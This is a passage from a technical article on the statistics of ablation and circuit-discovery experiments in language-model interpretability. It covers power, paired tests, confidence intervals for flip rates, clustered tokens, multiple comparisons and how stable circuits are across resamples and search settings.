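Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of examples. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. If the interval excludes zero, the effect is significant at the 5% level, meaning that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the true mean effect were zero.

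Pairing greatly reduces the number of examples needed, because losses vary far more between tokens than an ablation usually changes them. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats in both runs and a correlation of 0.98. The variance of the differences is then 2 × 2.5² × (1 − 0.98) = 0.25, so their standard deviation is 0.5 nats. If the experimenter instead ran the intact model on one set of tokens and the ablated model on another, the variance would be 12.5, and each set would need fifty times as many tokens for the same precision.

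Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using paired differences to compare two language models on the same questions. In his example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and he calculates that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula in fact cuts it by half, to 1/12. Because of this error, he estimates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, when the number should be about 727.

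An experimenter also has to decide whether the confidence interval is for the mean effect on the tested prompts or on all prompts of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals are wider for the population, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. In an ablation experiment with repeatable outputs, the mean effect on the tested prompts has no sampling error. The standard error above is for the mean effect on all prompts of the same kind.

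### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance. Half of all experiments would then produce an estimate below the threshold and miss it. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives the minimum detectable effect δ and, after rearranging, the sample size:

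δ = 2.8 × s / √n

n = (2.8 × s / δ)²

With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is 28², or 784. With 100 examples, δ is 0.14 nats.

| Examples | Standard error (nats) | Minimum detectable effect (nats) | Power for a true effect of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 52% |
| 784 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 98% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many examples. With 100 examples, a non-significant result is only weak evidence against an effect of 0.05 nats, since the experiment would miss an effect of that size five times out of six. A significant result would overstate the effect, because the estimate has to exceed 0.098 nats, about twice the true value, to count as significant.

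The standard deviation has to come from earlier data or a pilot. With 50 pilot examples, the estimate can easily be off by 20%, and the sample size calculated from it by 40%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against calculating power from the effect just observed. The calculation only restates the result, since a barely significant effect always comes out at about 50% power.

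The formula also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which fails when the whole effect comes from a few tokens. Take the component whose removal raises the loss by 0.4 nats on 1% of tokens, or 0.004 nats on average. The standard deviation is 0.04 nats, so the formula again gives a little under 800 tokens. But a sample of that size contains only about eight affected tokens, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Every difference would then be zero, and the experimenter would report a null result that appears very precise.

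Simulation works better in such cases. In the procedure Card and colleagues describe, the researcher specifies a process that generates data with the assumed effect, draws thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant effect in the right direction. For the rare-token component, one token in a hundred would be affected in the simulated data.

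### Underpowered experiments in language processing

Card and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers in language processing had largely ignored statistical power. They estimated the smallest improvement that each test set in GLUE could detect with 80% power. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests on which papers regularly claimed a new record.

| Test set | Examples | Minimum detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
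|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed improvement was much too small for the test to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used the other comparisons to predict what the result would have been. By that estimate, 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. Studies that used human raters were even smaller, and 69% of them rated 100 items or fewer.

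Small samples are harder to justify when an ablation experiment measures log-loss on ordinary text, because testing another thousand tokens takes almost no extra time or compute. Researchers still use samples of 100 mainly when each example requires a long generated answer, a carefully built prompt or a person's judgement.

### Flips and lost answers

For right and wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the examples on which both runs are right or both are wrong, and uses only b, the number of right answers lost, and c, the number gained:

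χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 latents, the model lost 74 right answers and gained 16, which gives (74 − 16)²/(74 + 16), or 37.4. For small counts, an exact version of the test assumes that each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Five losses and no gains have a p-value of 0.06, and six losses and no gains have 0.03, so an experiment with fewer than six changed answers cannot reach significance, however many prompts it contains.

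Like a fall in accuracy, the test detects only the net change, so it can miss an ablation that turns many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right. To check whether the flip rate itself differs from that of a control ablation, the experimenter can apply the same test to the two ablations, where b is the number of prompts that flip only under the ablation of interest and c is the number that flip only under the control.

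The usual 95% confidence interval for a flip rate p, measured on n examples, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula uses a normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 examples, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson's interval, which common statistical software provides, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both performed well at all sample sizes tested.

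| Flips | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

The first row is the most important for ablation, because experimenters often report that removing a component changed no answers. If the true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in 100 examples is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 3%. The one-sided 95% upper limit on r after no flips in 100 examples is therefore about 3%, and for n examples it is roughly 3/n. (Wilson's figure is slightly higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) Showing that an ablation flips fewer than one answer in a thousand would take about 3,000 examples without a flip.

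Evan Miller recommends the normal approximation with tests of many questions in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of examples. Wilson's interval is no worse in large samples, so using it for every flip rate avoids having to decide what counts as large.

Sampled answers add a second source of variation. If the experimenter draws K answers from each run, Evan Miller's formula becomes

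n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ²intact/K + σ²ablated/K) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true effect between prompts and the two σ² terms are the average variances between answers to the same prompt. He works through a case with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² equal to 1/6. Raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. No number of further answers could bring it below 6.6. Spending the same number of model runs on 1,980 questions with one answer each would bring it to 4.2 points, so new prompts are the better use of computing time if they are available. An experimenter interested in one particular prompt, like the puzzle that Zeng and colleagues studied, can only draw more answers. Log-loss avoids the problem, because the model's probabilities already contain what repeated sampling would estimate.

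### Tokens from the same document

All these formulas assume independent examples, but tokens from one document are not independent. A head that copies names will matter at many tokens in a short story and at hardly any in a table of chemical properties. After the head's effect has been measured on a few tokens of the story, the remaining tokens add less information than the same number of tokens from other documents would.

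Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. With m tokens from each document and a correlation of ρ between the ablation effects at two tokens of the same document,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of tokens / design effect

If a sample has 10,000 tokens, 50 from each of 200 documents, and the correlation between tokens in the same document is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The effective sample size is then about 2,900, and the true standard error is 1.86 times what the simple formula gives. Longer extracts help little, because with 200 documents and this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.05 = 4,000. Taking 10 tokens from each of 1,000 documents would give an effective sample size of about 6,900 for the same 10,000 tokens.

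Evan Miller measured the effect of such clusters on Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the questions were worth about a ninth of their number. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The correlation therefore has to come from data. The experimenter can skip the design effect and compute the standard error directly, by adding up the deviations from the mean within each document before squaring them:

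standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over documents of (Σ over its tokens of (d − mean d))² )

This formula is itself an approximation that is reliable only with many documents. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

Prompts written for an experiment also form clusters. If an experimenter makes 500 prompts by filling each of 10 templates with 50 sets of names, and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is again 3.45 and the effective sample size is 145. Adding more sets of names to the same templates could not raise it above 200.

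### Many heads and few controls

If an experimenter ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and tests each effect at the 5% level, about seven results should be significant even if every true mean effect is zero. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

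The stricter threshold reduces power. An effect now has to be 3.58 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and for 80% power the factor of 2.8 in the sample-size formula rises to 4.42. Detecting the effect of 0.05 nats then takes about 1,950 examples instead of 784. If the experimenter uses a discovery set to pick five candidate heads and tests only those on held-out examples, the significance threshold is 0.01 and the number of examples falls to about 1,170.

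With enough tokens, nearly every head will have a mean effect that differs significantly from zero, so a more useful question is whether a head matters more than matched controls do. A simple test ranks the effect among those of the controls. With B control ablations,

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) / (1 + B)

With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when ablating the component has a larger effect than every control. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.05/144, the corrected threshold for testing 144 heads, takes at least 2,879. If each head needs its own controls, for instance because they must disturb the model as much as ablating that head does, the full experiment takes more than 400,000 ablations.

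Adding more text does not lower this limit. Xu used 2,000 passages but compared each group of heads with only five random sets, so a rank-based p-value could not fall below 1/6, even for the group in OLMo with a z-score of 36. A z-score avoids the limit by assuming that control effects follow a normal distribution, but five draws are too few to check this. A single head in GPT-2 small has only 143 others to compare with, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/144, which is twenty times the corrected threshold. Groups of heads and random directions in the residual stream offer far more possible controls.

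### From 100 chess positions to 1,000

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reran a set of ablations with ten times as many examples. The model, a version of the open Qwen3-14B, chooses chess moves. Before it writes anything, it produces four "latent thoughts", vectors that it feeds back to itself in place of written reasoning. Kshirsagar replaced or removed these vectors in five ways and recorded whether the model's move was legal. The table gives the results for the model after reinforcement learning, with p-values from McNemar's test comparing each ablation with the intact run.

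| Change to the thoughts | Legal moves, 100 positions | p | Legal moves, 1,000 positions | Lost, gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – | 56.7% | – | – |
| One average vector | 58% | 1.00 | 56.5% | 11, 9 | 0.82 |
| Random noise | 60% | 0.50 | 55.5% | 33, 21 | 0.13 |
| Removed | 57% | 1.00 | 54.7% | 44, 24 | 0.021 |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 53% | 0.27 | 46.1% | 110, 4 | 6.7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
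| Zeros | 9% | < 0.001 | 11.3% | 456, 2 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³³ |

With 100 positions, only zeros had a significant effect. With 1,000, both kinds of removal did too. The p-value of 1.00 for plain removal with 100 positions was not evidence of no effect, because the 95% interval for the loss ran from about −5 to 7 percentage points. With 1,000 positions, the interval ran from 0.4 to 3.6. Detecting a loss of 2 points with 80% power would require roughly 1,300 positions if about 7% of them changed in one direction or the other.

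The result for plain removal is still fragile. Kshirsagar corrected the smaller experiment's comparison between models for five tests. The same correction here would set the significance threshold at 0.01, and the p-value of 0.021 would not meet it. The larger sample also contains the original 100 positions, so the two results are not independent. If an ablation has no effect, testing it at 100 positions and again at 1,000 gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one significant result, compared with 5% for a single test.

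Kshirsagar concludes that the content of the thoughts does not matter, because neither the average vector nor noise had a significant effect. The evidence is good for the average vector, where the interval for the loss runs from −0.7 to 1.1 points. For noise, it runs from −0.2 to 2.6, which includes the 2-point loss from removal. The p-value is below 0.05 for removal and above it for noise, but showing that removal does more harm would require a direct comparison of the two on the same positions.

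The larger sample does not easily explain the change in the padded version's results. In the smaller run, a net loss of 5 positions with a p-value of 0.27 implies that the model lost nine legal moves and gained four. The larger run included the same 100 positions but recorded only four gains. If the model had answered the shared positions identically both times, all four gains would have to fall in the first 100 of the 1,000 positions, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times, so the answers probably changed between runs. Kshirsagar reports that the intact model scored 61% in one evaluation and 58% in another on the same positions, and attributes the difference to numerical variation in the computation. A second run of the intact model on the 1,000 positions would show how many of the changed moves come from this variation.

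The larger sample also corrected a claim about rare errors. The model falsely declared checkmate on 19 of 100 positions before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards, which Kshirsagar describes as complete elimination. In the larger run, the intact model made this error on 5 of 1,000 positions. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of making no such errors in 100 positions. Finding no errors in 100 positions only gives an upper limit of 3%, which is six times that rate.

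### Examples, templates, controls and seeds

Kshirsagar did not rerun the model from before reinforcement learning on the larger sample. The paper's central claim, that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to losing its thoughts, therefore still depends on 100 positions and a single training run at each stage. Training again with a different random seed might produce a model that reacts differently, and testing more chess positions would not show whether it does.

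| What the experimenter adds | Uncertainty it reduces | Uncertainty it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the same kind | The mean effect on such examples in this model | Whether other wordings or models behave alike |
| Prompt templates or documents | How far the effect depends on wording or topic | Whether other models behave alike |
| Control ablations | How unusual the effect is among comparable ablations | The size of the effect itself |
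| Model seeds | Whether the effect recurs when training is repeated | Whether it occurs in other kinds of model |

A simplified formula for the variance of the mean effect shows why these are not interchangeable:

variance = (variance between seeds)/S + (variance between templates)/T + (variance between examples)/n

with S seeds, T templates and n examples in total. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.04 nats between seeds, 0.05 between templates and 0.5 between examples. One seed, five templates and 784 examples give a standard error of 0.049 nats. A hundred times as many examples would lower it only to 0.046, while five seeds with the original 784 examples would lower it to 0.034. The seed term drops out when the claim concerns one particular model, such as GPT-2 small, and a researcher who cannot afford to retrain a model should limit the claim in that way.

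Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, separates these kinds of repetition in a study of small sequence models. Each test set has 5,000 sequences per length, each model has four seeds, and random subspaces of the same dimension serve as controls for the ablated ones. In one check, Jiang removed a single direction from the activations and trained a new classifier to read the same information from what remained. Over 15 combinations of model and task with four seeds each, the new classifier came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Both exceptions were seeds of the same model on the same task, and only one was large. An experimenter who had trained that model once would have had a one-in-four chance of getting the seed with the large exception, and testing it on more sequences would only have measured its unusual result more precisely. Four seeds are still few, since a two-sided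 sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 even if all four show an effect in the same direction.

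## Would another sample single out the same parts?

Another sample of prompts usually singles out some of the same parts, but rarely all of them. When Méloux and colleagues repeated automatic circuit searches on resampled data, two circuits for the same model and task shared an average of 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. The disagreement may come from noisy estimates or from models having several interchangeable routes to the same answer.

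### From average effects to a list

To list the important parts of a model, a researcher estimates each part's average effect, ranks the parts, and keeps those above a cut-off. Parts with nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so another sample may produce a different list. Suppose a researcher keeps the ten attention heads with the largest estimated effects, and the true mean effects of the tenth and eleventh heads are 0.050 and 0.045 nats. With 784 examples and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, each estimate has a standard error of 0.018 nats. If the errors are independent, the eleventh head will have a larger estimate than the tenth in 42% of samples. Reducing that to 5% would take about 54,000 examples, although a few thousand are more than enough to show that both heads have an effect.

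There are more chances for such reversals in circuit searches, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and many have similar scores. Some searches also remove connections one at a time. Each removal changes the effects of the remaining connections, so an early reversal can alter many later choices.

### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a result would vary between samples without collecting new data. Each resample draws n examples at random with replacement from the original n, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and the researcher repeats the whole analysis on it. Suppose ablating head A raises log-loss by 0.10 nats on each of five prompts, while ablating head B raises it by 0.60 on one prompt and has no effect on the other four. Head B ranks first, with a mean of 0.12. A resample of five has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of omitting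 the one prompt where ablating B has an effect, so head A ranks first in about a third of resamples.

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists agree:

J = (parts in both lists) / (parts in at least one list)

Two lists of ten heads that share eight have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. The index is lower than the 80% of heads they share because each mismatch puts two heads in the denominator, one from each list. For lists of equal length, an index of 0.56 means that they share 72% of their parts.

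The index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. Two random sets of 200 connections in GPT-2 small have an expected index of 0.003, so even a low value can be far above chance. If one circuit has 50 connections and another has the same 50 plus 50 more, the index is 0.50 although the circuits do not conflict. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. Between searches with different random seeds on the name task, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mostly in size.

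### Circuits from resampled data

Measuring effects exactly takes a separate run for every connection on every prompt. Most searches therefore estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the connection's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the original and altered inputs.

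Méloux and colleagues compared exact effects with EAP estimates in GPT-2 small, on the name and year-range completion tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. Neither figure is large compared with those from ablation on ordinary text. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 400 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is precise enough to establish that a connection matters, but not to rank it against another whose effect differs by 2%.

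They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples for each combination of model and task. In a third task, verb agreement, the correct answer is the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Model | Names | Verb agreement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

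The overall mean of 0.561 includes a perfect score for GPT-2 on verb agreement. That score is trivial because the search returned only one connection. The other seven combinations average 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their connections. Only the one-connection circuit passes. But a fixed threshold is hard to apply to small circuits. With the full data, the search found seven connections for the name task in each Llama model, and replacing one of the seven lowers the index to 0.75.

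Many of these circuits also reproduced the model poorly. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in Llama-3.2-1B and 69% in the instruction-tuned version. Their instability shows that the search is unreliable in these cases, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism.

Fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the mean index was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual connections are to sampling noise. But a fresh dataset should vary at least as much as a resample of the same size, and the circuits from fresh datasets disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B on 15% of name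 prompts, compared with 66% for those from the bootstrap. The fresh datasets therefore probably differed from the resamples in some other way, such as size.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect than changing the data. For the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama, a variant that uses the gradient only at the two endpoints found nine connections, only one of which was in the six-connection reference circuit. Five settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. An error rate this high probably means that none of the circuits reproduces much of the model's behavior, though equal error could also mean that they are interchangeable.

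Part of each circuit may still be stable. Across 330 searches with different settings for the years task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent appeared in 92%. *CIRCUS* (2026) found that connections selected under all 25 of its settings had an average estimated influence about 70 times that of connections selected under only one. But the rank correlation between how often a connection was selected and its measured ablation effect was only 0.29, so selection frequency is a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

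### Resampling, rephrasing and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes variation between samples from the same distribution, variation between wordings of the same task, and variation from prompt to prompt in how well one circuit reproduces the model.

They reduce variation between samples by correcting a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation moved equally far at every step. Their method, CEAP, uses the distance it actually moved:

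EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the next, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 3 = 3.0. CEAP multiplies each step's rise by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. This is the actual change in the score if each gradient holds throughout its step. Wu and colleagues prove that when separate branches add up to the output, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while EAP-IG may not.

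The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and, for each task, used four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. Four samples give only six pairs to compare, and those pairs are not independent, so the evidence that CEAP increases overlap is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

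Better scoring did not remove the variation between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Averaging over both groups gives a mixture of circuits that the model may never use on a single prompt, and the mixture changes with the number of prompts from each template. Fixing those numbers removes this sampling noise, but the result still depends on which templates the researcher included.

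Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also examined weight-sparse models, in which a single compact circuit might serve every template. As sparsity increased, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, which suggests that the models were reusing the same few parts for everything. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' conclusion, since averages over similar mixtures of templates can agree even when the templates use different circuits.

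Wu and colleagues consider the variation between single prompts largely benign. They measure how far a circuit falls short of the full model by

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's score) / (change in the full model's score)|

where the change is between an altered prompt and the original. Like loss recovered, this ratio can become extreme when its denominator is close to zero. If the full model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, unfaithfulness is 10, although the scores differ by only 0.10. On one verb-agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's score barely changed, which probably also explains some of the outliers of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues reported.

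This explains the extreme values, but some of the variation still matters. On prompts where the full model's score changed little, importance was also spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of the total. The absolute error on these prompts is small, but the circuit is a less complete account of what the model does on them.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

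Two circuits with little overlap may still do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by running each circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. In their task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. All the words in a sequence come from the same frequency band, so some sequences use rare words and others common ones, while the task stays the same.

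The study covers five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with four word-frequency bands and a control condition that samples words by their frequency. Three independent samples for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. The search method was ACDC, which removes a connection if overwriting it with its value from an altered input barely changes the model's predictions.

The table compares the circuits' structure with their performance. The "core" is the set of connections found in all five conditions, and the "gain" is the increase in accuracy from adding a circuit's remaining connections to the core.

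| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated searches within the same band, though the confidence interval for this gap excluded zero in every model. The added connections helped on other bands nearly as much as on their own, and circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy on another sample from the same band. A researcher with only one circuit per band could not have seen the variation within bands, and could easily have concluded that the models process rare and common words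 differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as those found in one condition only. This description is probably wrong, because the gains match the entire gap between the core and full circuits, and the researchers report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The results support the claim that whole circuits transfer between bands, but don't show what the connections unique to one band do.

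Circuits also transfer less completely from common words to rare ones than in the other direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on common words had an accuracy of 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Even so, the two kinds of circuit are not fully interchangeable, because the common-word circuits lose accuracy on rare words.

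A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it would have detected specialisation that was there. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt and the other recalling a memorised pair. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired only copying and ablating feed-forward layers impaired only recall, which confirmed that the rules used separate parts. The test then gave a Jaccard index of 0.789 between repeated searches for the same rule and 0.211 between searches for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect a clean split between attention and feed-forward layers, though a subtler split in a larger model would be harder to find.

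According to the power analysis, the main experiment had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller advantages. It found a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Neither result establishes this. Under zero ablation, the three largest models gained less than half a point on any band, so there was almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger than under resampling but too uncertain to be significant. The circuits may still be slightly specialised.

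The researchers also calculated that detecting structural gaps as small as those in the table takes two to five independent searches per band, and they recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 searches took about 736 hours of GPU time. A second set of 75 circuits, for verb agreement, also differed in structure and transferred well.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

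The measured accuracy of a circuit depends on whether the experimenter keeps whole components or only the selected connections. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 20 later components and the search selects two of those connections. A connection-level test keeps those two and ablates the other 18, while a component-level test keeps all 20 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the core's components raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points, from 12% to about 97%, in Pythia-1.4b. The core includes most of the relevant components but lacks many of the connections that the task requires, and the component-level test restores them.

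The 85-point figure applies to this incomplete core. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 88% accuracy at the connection level, so a component-level test could raise that by at most 12 points. A high component-level score is good evidence that a set of heads and feed-forward layers is sufficient, but it is not evidence of which connections between them matter.

Measured stability also depends on whether a study compares components or connections. If two circuits contain the same ten heads but connect them differently, their Jaccard index is 1 for components and may be 0 for connections. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about stability from the same circuits.

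### Poor estimates or interchangeable routes

If circuits differ between samples only because the estimates are noisy, more data should make them agree. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated searches using 8 to 128 images and found that the overlap between the circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, rose steadily as the number of images increased. Sampling noise therefore accounts for part of the instability in small samples.

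However, a circuit is not necessarily unique just because searches on larger samples all find it. Suppose that either of two connections, A and B, is enough to produce an answer, and that removing A alone raises the loss by 0.010 nats and removing B alone raises it by 0.011. A search that removes the less damaging connection first will discard A and then has to keep B. In small samples, sampling error often reverses the order, so some circuits contain A and others B. With enough data the search always keeps B and the Jaccard index reaches 1, but A would still have worked. Redundancy makes the search sensitive to small errors, so redundancy and sampling error can both contribute to disagreement about the same circuit.

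The copying experiments contain evidence of both. Connections found in only one condition mostly ranked near or beyond the cut-off on an independent measure of importance, as expected of borderline choices. But removing everything outside the core in Pythia-1.4b left only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, so the connections outside it matter collectively, even though each circuit does well without some of them. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model except the smallest.

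Interchangeable connections would explain this pattern, because a rule that keeps only unanimous choices discards both A and B. But the core might also fail because it lacks many small contributions that have no substitutes. Ablating the suspected alternatives separately and then together would help distinguish these explanations. The alternatives are unlikely to be separate circuits, because removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model left accuracy at 0.44% or less. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore claim to have shown that searches are noisy and circuits are not unique, but they do not claim to have shown that the models contain independent pathways.

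Interchangeable components complicate attempts to obtain stable circuits by keeping only reliable parts. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, applies 1,000 random deletions to the data, estimates how often the search would select each component, and leaves out those selected too rarely to meet a threshold. The resulting circuits were highly stable over 40 random seeds. However, if two components are interchangeable and the search selects each about half the time, a high threshold excludes both. A stable circuit therefore still needs a test of whether it performs the task.

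Researchers also cannot assume that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median pair shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap. In about 23% of pairs, one circuit had 10 connections and the other at least 5,000, which limits their overlap (Jaccard index) to 0.002. But among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits.

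The results probably differ from those of the copying study because Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings and checked that their circuits performed the task, while Mahale varied the settings, including the replacement values and the measure of success. When Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and dominant layers, 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. Holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered this share by only 0.1 percentage points, while holding the measure fixed lowered it by 13.8. A bootstrap with one set of settings would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

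## What does held-out natural text add to purpose-written prompts?

Held-out examples give an estimate of a component's effect that isn't inflated by the chance variation that helped to select the component. Natural text shows how often the effect occurs and what else the component does. Fresh prompts from a template are held out but artificial, and a web page isn't held out if it is where the experimenter first noticed the head being tested.

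### Held out from what?

Researchers use "held out" in three senses, and each guards against a different error.

| Test examples kept out of | Error this prevents | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of components | Overstating the effect of components that looked good by luck | Pick heads on one set of examples and measure them on another |
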